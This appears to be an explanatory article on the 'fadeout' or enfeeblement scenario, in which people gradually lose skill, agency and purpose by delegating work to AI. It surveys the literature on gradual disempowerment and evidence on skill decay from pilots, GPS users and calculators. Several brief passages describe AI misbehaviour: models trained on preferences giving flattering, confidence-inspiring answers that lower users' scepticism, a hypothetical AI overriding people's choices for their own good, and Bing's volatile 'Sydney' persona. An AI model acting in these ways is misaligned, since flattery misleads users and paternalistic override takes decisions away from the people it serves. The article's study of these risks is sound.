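# Human obsolescence under advanced AI: the gradual loss of skill, agency and purpose

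## What the scenario claims and where it comes from

Human obsolescence under advanced AI is the prospect that people could live comfortably in a civilisation that no longer needs them to run it. In this fadeout scenario, people no longer have the skills, make the decisions or pursue the purposes that once shaped their world. Most writing on the dangers of AI is instead about machines that kill people or seize power.

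The strongest form of the claim assumes that AI systems work as intended, that they don't kill or conquer anyone, and that everyone has food, housing and medicine. People still vote, own things and give instructions. But their instructions count for less each decade because they understand less and less of what they are asking about, and eventually they could not take back control even if they wanted to. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call the path to this outcome "a gradual slide into dependence", and they think it could happen even if society provides for everyone who has lost a job.

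### The chain of steps

The argument has seven steps. They need separate treatment because the evidence for them differs a great deal.

1. AI outperforms people. Systems do a growing range of mental work better, faster or more cheaply than the people who used to do it.
2. People delegate the work. *Delegation* means handing a task or a decision to an AI system. It is often a case of *cognitive offloading*, which means using an external tool to reduce the mental work a task demands (a shopping list is a modest example).
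3. Skills fade. *Deskilling* is losing a skill one once had, through lack of practice. It shows up in *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does the task when the AI is not available.
4. Decisions follow the work. Someone who can no longer judge the options tends to accept whatever the system recommends, and after a while the organisation stops asking for a human opinion.
5. Purpose weakens. People have less reason to try when a machine would do the thing better and nobody depends on their effort.
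6. Children start lower. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the tool was there from the start. Children also miss *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it.
7. Return becomes hard. By the time anyone wants the work back, the teachers, the training posts and the habit of learning have gone.

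Most of the scenario is empirical. Researchers can measure whether doctors or programmers get worse at their jobs after a year with an AI assistant, and whether the skill comes back. The claims about children and about return are also empirical, but much harder to test, because no generation has yet grown up with today's AI. The claims about purpose are partly empirical and partly evaluative. A survey can measure whether people feel less needed, but it cannot settle whether a life of chosen hobbies is worth less than a life of needed work. The verdict on the end state is entirely evaluative, so someone could accept all seven steps and still be content with where they lead.

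The likelihood of a chain this long is easy to overestimate. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 21 percent. But not every step depends on the one before it. A firm full of competent people may still hand its decisions to AI because its rivals move faster, so the later steps could happen even if skills survive.

*Agency*, the central term in these arguments, means the capacity to set one's own goals, decide between options and affect what happens. Published definitions emphasise choice more than effects. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026) defines a student's agency as the ability to make intentional, informed and autonomous choices. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life without external control, and likens a person who has lost it to a slave.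 That comparison fits the fadeout scenario awkwardly, because an obedient AI gives no orders. People in that scenario would be more like hotel guests, who can choose anything on the menu but have no part in running the hotel. Their daily choices could multiply even as they lost their effect on what happens.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI already outperforms most people in parts of programming, but for many other occupations this first step of the scenario is still a forecast. The strongest public models, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Software suits these systems well because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Much other work can't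 be checked this way. Nobody can find out in an afternoon, for example, whether a plan for a school is a good one.

### From Forster to the AI-risk literature

The scenario is much older than advanced AI. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes people living alone in underground rooms where buttons summon food, music, clothing and a hot bath. The engineers who designed the Machine have died. They left full directions, but each successor has mastered only a portion of them. Nobody understands the whole Machine, and people serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". A celebrated lecturer warns audiences against first-hand ideas. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. When the music develops a fault and the bath water begins to stink, people complain but eventually get used to it. When the beds fail to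 appear, the repair committee admits that the repair equipment needs repair. Soon afterwards the Machine stops, and the people inside die.

Forster's story already contains most of the chain, but his people die because the Machine breaks. With that ending, the case against dependence is about safety. A society that cannot repair its own life support could be ruined by a single fault, and a more reliable machine would remove much of the worry. If the machine instead runs perfectly forever, the objection has to be about what has become of the people.

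The version without a breakdown reached a wide technical audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski thought that society would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had no practical choice but to accept their decisions, without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. Society's problems would grow more complex, machine-made decisions would bring better results, and eventually switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He also described an outcome in which a small elite keeps control and looks after everyone else, supplying hobbies and treating discontent as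 an illness. He wrote that those people might be happy but would not be free.

Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Joy himself mainly feared self-replicating robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology. In the essay, he also recounts asking the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. His answer can be read as reassurance or as a fair description of the problem, since the loss of skill, agency and purpose would also be gradual.

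In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, retold Forster's story and added an argument about teaching. He estimated that more than a hundred billion people have lived and that they have spent on the order of a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because civilisation could continue only if each generation taught the next. Once machines can store and apply this knowledge, people lose the practical incentive to pass it on. They would then become "passengers in a cruise ship run by machines", and Russell expected the process to be very hard to reverse.

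Within a few years, catalogues of AI risk listed the idea, usually as *enfeeblement*, meaning that people lose the capacity to govern themselves by relying on machines. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, used the term for people becoming physically or mentally weaker through AI's assistance or interference. They added that weakened institutions might mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations, making other disasters more likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, listed enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards, alongside weaponisation, deception and power-seeking. In their account, organisations voluntarily cede control to keep up with a faster world, displaced workers struggle to re-enter automated industries, and people have few incentives to learn anything. The 2023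 overview by Hendrycks and his co-authors added that this dependence could reinforce itself, because AI makes society's problems faster and more complex, and relying on AI even more may be the only feasible way to cope.

These texts argue from incentives and illustrate the result with fiction. Russell and both Hendrycks papers refer to *WALL-E*, the animated film about passengers on an automated spaceship. The texts make the scenario understandable, but they do not measure whether or how fast it happens.

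The idea goes by several names, including fadeout and enfeeblement, and overlaps with "human obsolescence", "loss of agency" and "gradual disempowerment". The last of these means the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each. Cotra's *What we're doing here* introduced the blog *Planned Obsolescence* as an attempt to think ahead to a future in which AI makes "all the most important decisions". The names differ in emphasis. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell's version puts too much weight on knowledge and autonomy. For Rousse, the deeper loss would be the capacity to care, which he treats as a set of skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with other people around it. On this view, the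 main harm is weakened purpose, which a society could suffer even if it kept its technical know-how.

### How it differs from other AI risks

The fadeout scenario differs from extinction because people survive, and from a hostile takeover because it doesn't require an AI that pursues its own aims against human wishes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) classifies AI in conflict with human goals as a system failure, but puts "loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction. That category includes people who delegate key decisions and end up "cognitively enfeebled".

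People often confuse the fadeout scenario with ordinary unemployment. A worker who loses a job loses income and standing, but the economy still needs human work somewhere, and retraining or a benefit payment can help. In the fadeout scenario, people may have enough money but lose their reasons to strive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes this distinction, but rejects the gloomy conclusion for assuming that machines will exhaust the possibilities for worthwhile human effort.

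Dependence alone is not fadeout either. City-dwellers depend on farmers and power engineers, but nobody calls city-dwellers obsolete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, whatever their formal rights. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative.

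How seriously specialists take this risk depends on how they are asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which panel members rate risks, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. In late 2025, their 272 experts considered 24 risks. A related category, overreliance and unsafe use, came eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity. The severity scale may explain part of the gap. It covered five years, and its benchmarks for a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It also allowed for civilisation-scale intangible harm, but a loss that takes generations, among people who remain well fed, would hardly register by 2030.

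### Why obedient AI does not rule it out

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, is the standard answer to the threat of takeover. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes two phases. In Phase 1, society has to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If it succeeds, it faces the "Phase 2" problem of finding a stable arrangement in a world where AI is more capable than people at almost everything.

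In this scenario, people lose skills through ordinary use of AI. When a user asks an AI system to write a report, the user gets the report but no practice at writing one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes enfeeblement as the sum of countless small delegations, each of which seems rational in isolation. It is therefore hard to identify a particular request that the AI should have refused.

Training can push in the same direction. Developers often train models on which answers people prefer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when such answers lower their scepticism and encourage overreliance. A model trained on those preferences will learn to produce more answers of this kind. Rousse calls this *catering*, meaning that the system satisfies the immediate request but does nothing for what people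 want to want, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's phrase.

One objection is that a properly aligned AI would look after people's long-run interests and so would foresee enfeeblement. Russell largely accepts this. He wrote that machines may well understand that people value their competence, and may insist that humans keep responsibility for their own well-being, "But we myopic, lazy humans may disagree." Years of hard study to learn what a machine already knows can look pointless to any one person, and if everyone reasons that way the species loses its autonomy. Economists call this pattern a tragedy of the commons. An AI that overrode people's choice for their own good would preserve their skills but reduce their agency. If it respected the choice, they would continue to lose skills. Systems might instead teach by default and let users opt out, but that works only if enough users accept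 being slower. Much therefore depends on why people and organisations hand the work over in the first place.

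## Why people and organisations hand cognitive work to machines

People usually delegate a task to AI because it answers sooner and often better than they would. A translator who receives a forty-page manual on Thursday evening might paste it into a chatbot just to finish sooner. Firms delegate partly because competitors who do so can charge less, and governments because they face rival states and tight budgets. These pressures also affect people who would rather not delegate. A translator who loves the work can still lose clients to someone who uses AI to deliver by Friday at a tenth of the price.

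### How much work people delegate now

Most US workers still do not delegate work to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey from late 2025 in which 21 percent of workers did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier.

For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users of its Claude models, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Anthropic sells the product, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees, so the result describes early adopters. Delegation is already routine in programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, and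 the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions gave the AI more autonomy even when both products used the same model. Some of this difference is probably self-selection, since people who want to hand over a whole job will pick the tool built for it.

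The trend is mixed. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that collaborative use, where the AI complements what the user can do, had risen slightly by February. The people who delegated most in the June survey were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning. Delegation may be good for them, but the finding would be the same if the harms came later or fell on someone else.

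### Why competition pushes firms and states further

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the institutional argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up. A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, whereas an expert takes years to train. Employers also owe workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, and owe almost nothing comparable for an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for a task, and people stop studying for it, once it looks likely to go to AI. Skills could therefore start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace them.

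By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative, but even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The obvious way for a manager to get more output is to let the agents wait less often. Even a manager who thinks highly of the staff's judgement may do this, because their approval is the slowest part of the process.

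Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A firm that has redesigned its jobs in this way cannot reverse the change just by cancelling its subscription.

People will probably compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that such teams could win because they are faster, even if the AI's contribution pulls their work away from what people value. Every team would still include a person, so a count of human jobs would not show the change.

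Kulveit and colleagues argue that military and economic rivalry, cheaper administration, and greater control give states reasons to delegate work to AI. An AI official that the government can keep under control takes no bribes and builds no personal power base. It also has no conscience that might lead it to refuse an order, which a ruler might see as an advantage. This argument rests on incentives and history, not on measurements of how much governments already delegate.

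### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about what happens once institutions no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions would break down without people's labour and consent. They think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

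Wages tie the economy to what people want. Workers receive around 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Cafés sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers get their money from work. If AI did the work, people would lose much of that income, and businesses would lose much of their reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous, perhaps through investments or state payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. The fadeout scenario is a version of this. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

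The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, an idea can spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. They concede that the harm was small. The example is also weak evidence for a claim about culture as a whole, because Sydney became famous by fascinating people.

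States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would not need its citizens' labour for revenue or soldiers' cooperation to keep order. The nearest existing cases are *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

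*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly well off by world standards but cannot vote their rulers out. That combination makes them the more instructive cases for the fadeout scenario. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so oil money does not end representation by itself. Whether democracy or oil came first seems to matter a great deal. The paper makes a similar point about timing, arguing that governments should pass a tax on AI use now, while they still have a reason to care what citizens need.

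Mowshowitz otherwise agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's power to withhold their work or rebel. The Norwegian counterexample doesn't refute his version, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country.

### How pressure in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as easily as good, so voters might not rein in the economy, and a healthy culture might not rein in the state. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people then depend on a government that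 no longer needs them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a spiral that starts with culture, in which distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics to bad economic regulation, and bad regulation to faster AI adoption, which distorts values further. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, but researchers still dispute how large that effect was.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to their society and fight about it, so a trend can stall, reverse or take different courses in different countries. The objection is fair for the early stages, when people still have votes and employers still need them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to argue that AI surveillance could suppress it, which assumes that the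 process is already well advanced.

So far, people have grown more uneasy about AI while using it more. Half of US adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021, as Margondai and colleagues report. People can dislike the general trend and still want help finishing their own work on time. If opposition is to slow delegation, it will probably have to work through laws, unions or professional rules, since people who hold back on their own put themselves at a disadvantage and change almost nothing.

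### Comparative advantage and the wage

Economists have long had a reason to expect that people will always have useful work to do. Under the principle of *comparative advantage*, two parties can gain by dividing up work even when one is better at everything, because the better one's time is limited.

Suppose an AI system can review 60 contracts or write 12 lesson plans in an hour, while a person can do only one of either. In the time it takes to write one lesson plan, the system could review five contracts, but the person could review only one. The person should therefore write lesson plans. Each plan the person writes saves the system five minutes, enough to review five more contracts, so total output goes up.

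If the plans are equally good, no school will pay the person more for one than the cost of five minutes of AI time. If AI time costs $600 an hour, that limit is $50, and the person can make a decent living. If it costs $6 an hour, the limit is 50 cents. Comparative advantage holds in both cases, so it guarantees useful work, but whether that work pays enough to live on depends on how scarce computing power remains. An employer also has to explain the job and check the result, and if that costs more than 50 cents, nobody will hire the person at the lower rate. The limit doesn't apply where customers specifically want a human, as many would for a nanny or a priest.

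Wages could also be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This may be because the remaining human tasks are valuable bottlenecks while there are plenty of them, but later too many workers compete for too few tasks. The result depends on the assumption that AI eventually takes every task, which defenders of human work dispute, but a decade of rising pay would be consistent with either view.

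### Living on property

People who cannot earn a living might still own assets. Retirees already live on savings and pensions, and the law protects them even though the rest of society could easily rob them. If people held shares in the AI economy and courts enforced their rights, they could in principle live well for as long as that economy prospered.

Owning capital may well secure comfort, but it is less likely to secure influence, because other capital may grow faster. Human owners might begin with half of all capital and earn 3 percent a year, perhaps because they insist on understanding their investments, while the other half grows at 10 percent under AI management. After thirty years the human owners would be more than twice as rich but would hold about 12 percent of the total. They could avoid this by letting AI manage their money as well, but then they would own the capital without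 directing it. Mowshowitz expects this handover to be the usual pattern, since people who let their AI systems act autonomously will outcompete those who don't.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite its strong starting position. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, so the example also suggests that people can lose power and keep their wealth. But most people today own far less than an aristocrat did and would have to rely on redistribution by a state that no longer needed them. Property rights are also only as secure as the courts and police that enforce them. Working people expect to retire one day, which gives the whole society a reason to keep pensions safe, but it is not obvious who would have that reason if everyone had already retired.

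### The pace of adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in a broad set of fields, largely for safety reasons.

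The evidence on the pace of adoption is mixed. If the best uses of AI require a company to redesign its jobs, as the interviews at 58 companies suggest, most companies will take a while to adopt them. But adoption has been quick by historical standards. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4 percent of US adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the rate for personal computers three years after their introduction. Trying a chatbot once is much less than reorganising a hospital, so the comparison is weak evidence about the kind of adoption Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. New firms are a more serious problem for their view, because a company founded around AI has no old structure to change and can take customers from companies that have one.

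Slow adoption would make an abrupt collapse of human influence less likely and give legislatures and professions time to decide what to keep in human hands. Kapoor and colleagues still want to remove some obstacles. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want to make drug testing faster. Each such reform may be justified and still move more work to machines. The fadeout scenario can also happen slowly. If a hospital takes fifteen years to hand diagnosis over to AI, its doctors will do a little less of it each year.

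## How unused skills fade, and what earlier tools did to them

A doctor in that hospital would lose practice long before losing a job. The harm depends on how fast an unused skill fades and on whether watching a machine do the work counts as practice. Psychologists have measured how quickly skills fade since the early twentieth century. The best evidence on whether watching counts as practice comes from older tools such as autopilots.

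### What practice keeps going

Repetition makes a skill partly automatic, so it takes less attention, and people learn from each attempt what they got wrong. Continuing to practise after the first faultless attempt is called *overlearning*, and many psychologists consider it the best protection against forgetting.

Someone who fails a test after a long break may still have the skill. Theories of disuse distinguish how firmly a memory is stored from how easily a person can retrieve it. Someone who last spoke French at school may struggle to order lunch on the first day in Lyon but be chatting with the waiter by the end of the week. Most of the French was still in memory, but it took a few days of use to retrieve. A test on the first day would overstate the permanent loss, but spreading the test over the week would hide how much the visitor struggled on arrival.

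### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, researchers trained a group to a set standard, tested them straight away, kept them from practising for a while and then tested them again.

Arthur and colleagues compared such different tests using an effect size called *d*, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose trainees finish a course with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10. A *d* of −1.4 means their average later drops to 56, a score that about 92 percent of them would have beaten on the last day of the course.

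In their summary, Arthur and colleagues report almost no loss immediately after training and a *d* of about −1.4 after more than a year without use, but their detailed results are less consistent. The table compares those results with a replication using studies from the same period, from Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023). Tatel included only procedural skills, meaning learned physical actions such as inserting a breathing tube, and the table shows the accuracy results. The number of results behind each figure is in parentheses.

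| Time without practice | 1998 review, all skills | 2023 replication, procedural skills |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
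| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 column, people lost more after one week than after two months. Forgetting can't work like that, so the pattern must partly reflect the different tasks researchers chose. The figure for more than a year, which writers on AI and skills often quote, is based on three results. Across the whole review, 88 percent of the data came from laboratories. Tatel found a much smaller loss in the first week, which suggests that the memorised facts included in the 1998 review may account for much of its early drop.

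In the 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, showed an average loss of −1.15, against −0.75 for physical tasks. This is worrying because AI mostly takes over cognitive work. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted curves to these data and got half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical skills. These half-lives are less precise than they look, because Arthur and colleagues compared cognitive with physical tasks only by averaging over all the time gaps, and they concluded that their data were unsuitable for fitting a curve.

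The largest review so far is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's project, which covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates that performance falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. People lost half of their gains from training after about six and a half months in accuracy and about 13 months in speed. Tatel's dissertation estimates that someone who did better than 90 percent of the group at the end of training would, after nine to twelve months of little use, do better than about 61 percent of the group did when freshly trained. But how long people went without practice explained only about 14 percent of the variation between accuracy results, so the type of task and the way people learned it must matter a great deal.

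Workplace training seems to hold up better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results and found an average loss of −0.38, with no clear linear relationship between the amount lost and the length of the gap.

So it is well established that unused skills fade, but not how fast. Almost all of these studies involve people who learned a skill fairly recently and then stopped using it completely. A radiologist or translator who starts delegating to AI has years of practice beyond the point of mastery and still sees the work every day. Both differences should slow the loss, and airline pilots are the best-studied group in this position.

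### Pilots who watch the computer fly

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft where a flight management computer handles navigation. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and its guidance display off, and none ever practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

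The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. With the autopilot and guidance display off, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 arrival segments. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in seven of 48 segments, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to start a descent that they had just read off the chart and said aloud. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were in the plan and what had to happen next. Casner described this skill to Inside Science: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

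The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the crew, then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed that the altimeter was wrong, but 12 followed it anyway until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 relied on the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, and the rest needed four to 13. Pilots who had practised puzzling failures during airline training did no better, perhaps because the drills cover only a few familiar ones.

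In principle these pilots had been practising all along, because airlines expect crews to follow and check what the computer does. Casner and colleagues asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the idea that supervision maintains a skill only if the supervisor is mentally doing the task, but it would also fit if some pilots were simply less attentive than others.

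Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure a decline. The evidence for a decline comes partly from an older experiment they describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. Those pilots showed the same split, with hand-eye skills largely intact and cognitive skills much weaker. Aviation rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in clear weather, but flying on instruments requires practice within the past six months.

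### Drivers who follow directions

Satellite navigation takes over a cognitive skill that most adults have. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, on two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. People can solve such mazes by building a mental map, which depends on the brain's hippocampus, or by memorising a sequence of turns, which depends on the caudate nucleus. Spoken GPS directions resemble a sequence of turns, so if practice matters, heavy users should be worse at building mental maps.

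Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use tended to notice slightly fewer landmarks and draw slightly poorer maps of a maze. Five of the 11 measures reached statistical significance, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between people.

Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the 50. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −0.68 for one maze score and −0.52 for map drawing. These are large effects, but the sample is so small that the plausible range for the first figure runs from −0.91 to −0.10.

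Bad navigators might also use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower than light users did. But people in this study apparently couldn't judge their own sense of direction. Their ratings had no significant relationship with any score in one maze, and in the other, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse on the main test of mental mapping. So the ratings can't rule out that poor navigators use GPS more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, noted how little research there is on GPS use and unaided navigation, and Dahmani and Bohbot's study does not settle the matter.

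The narrower claim that people learn less about a route when they use GPS has better support. Dahmani and Bohbot cite several earlier studies in which GPS users learned less about the route they travelled than people who used a map, had no aid, or followed an experimenter. Poorer learning of a new route is easier to demonstrate than the loss of an existing skill.

### Calculators in school

Margondai and colleagues report that two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving. Many parents and teachers had expected calculators to ruin children's arithmetic. In many of the studies in the older meta-analysis, pupils took the exam without calculators, so the result partly reflects unaided performance. The exception was fourth grade, where average pupils did slightly better without calculators.

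These gains came in classrooms that still taught arithmetic. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says calculators help "provided pupils are taught mental methods alongside calculator and other methods". The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* adds that primary pupils should use them regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils need more frequent access so they learn when not to use one.

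There is much less evidence about what happens after school. Few studies checked whether pupils kept their skills. Someone who did well in an exam at 15 may be unable to do long division at 40, though most adults who can't do it don't seem to mind.

### Technology and the ageing mind

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) found evidence against the "digital dementia" hypothesis, the wider fear that a lifetime of digital tools weakens thinking in general. It combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was about 69. Those who used digital technology had 58 percent lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who didn't. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, for example, roughly 10 in every 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over time, for six years on average, the rate of cognitive decline was about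 26 percent lower among users.

Healthy, educated and well-off people are more likely to own a computer, which might explain the association between technology use and cognition. Benge and Scullin say in a later brief (2026) that they checked whether each study had adjusted for socioeconomic status, health, social support and characteristics that help the brain cope with ageing. The association survived such adjustments. It is harder to rule out that people stop using computers because their memory is already failing, and Benge and Scullin call for more work on whether declining cognition reduces computer use or the reverse. *Digital Technology Use and Dementia Risk in Older Adults* (Huang, Yu and Thorpe, 2025) criticises existing research for measuring technology use and cognition at a single moment.

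*Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function* describes a study in which older adults who had crossed the "digital divide" had a 57 percent lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. But people who learn to use the internet at 75 are probably healthier to begin with than those who don't, so this cannot settle the question either.

Benge and Scullin's meta-analysis is good evidence against the idea that screen use damages the brain, but it has little bearing on whether a particular skill survives when a machine takes over the task. The studies it covers measured general cognition and dementia, and someone can score well on a memory test and still get lost without a phone. Any protection for ageing brains may also come from the effort of learning to use a computer late in life and solving unfamiliar problems. If so, the benefit could shrink as AI makes computers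 easier to use.

### Why some tools did less harm than others

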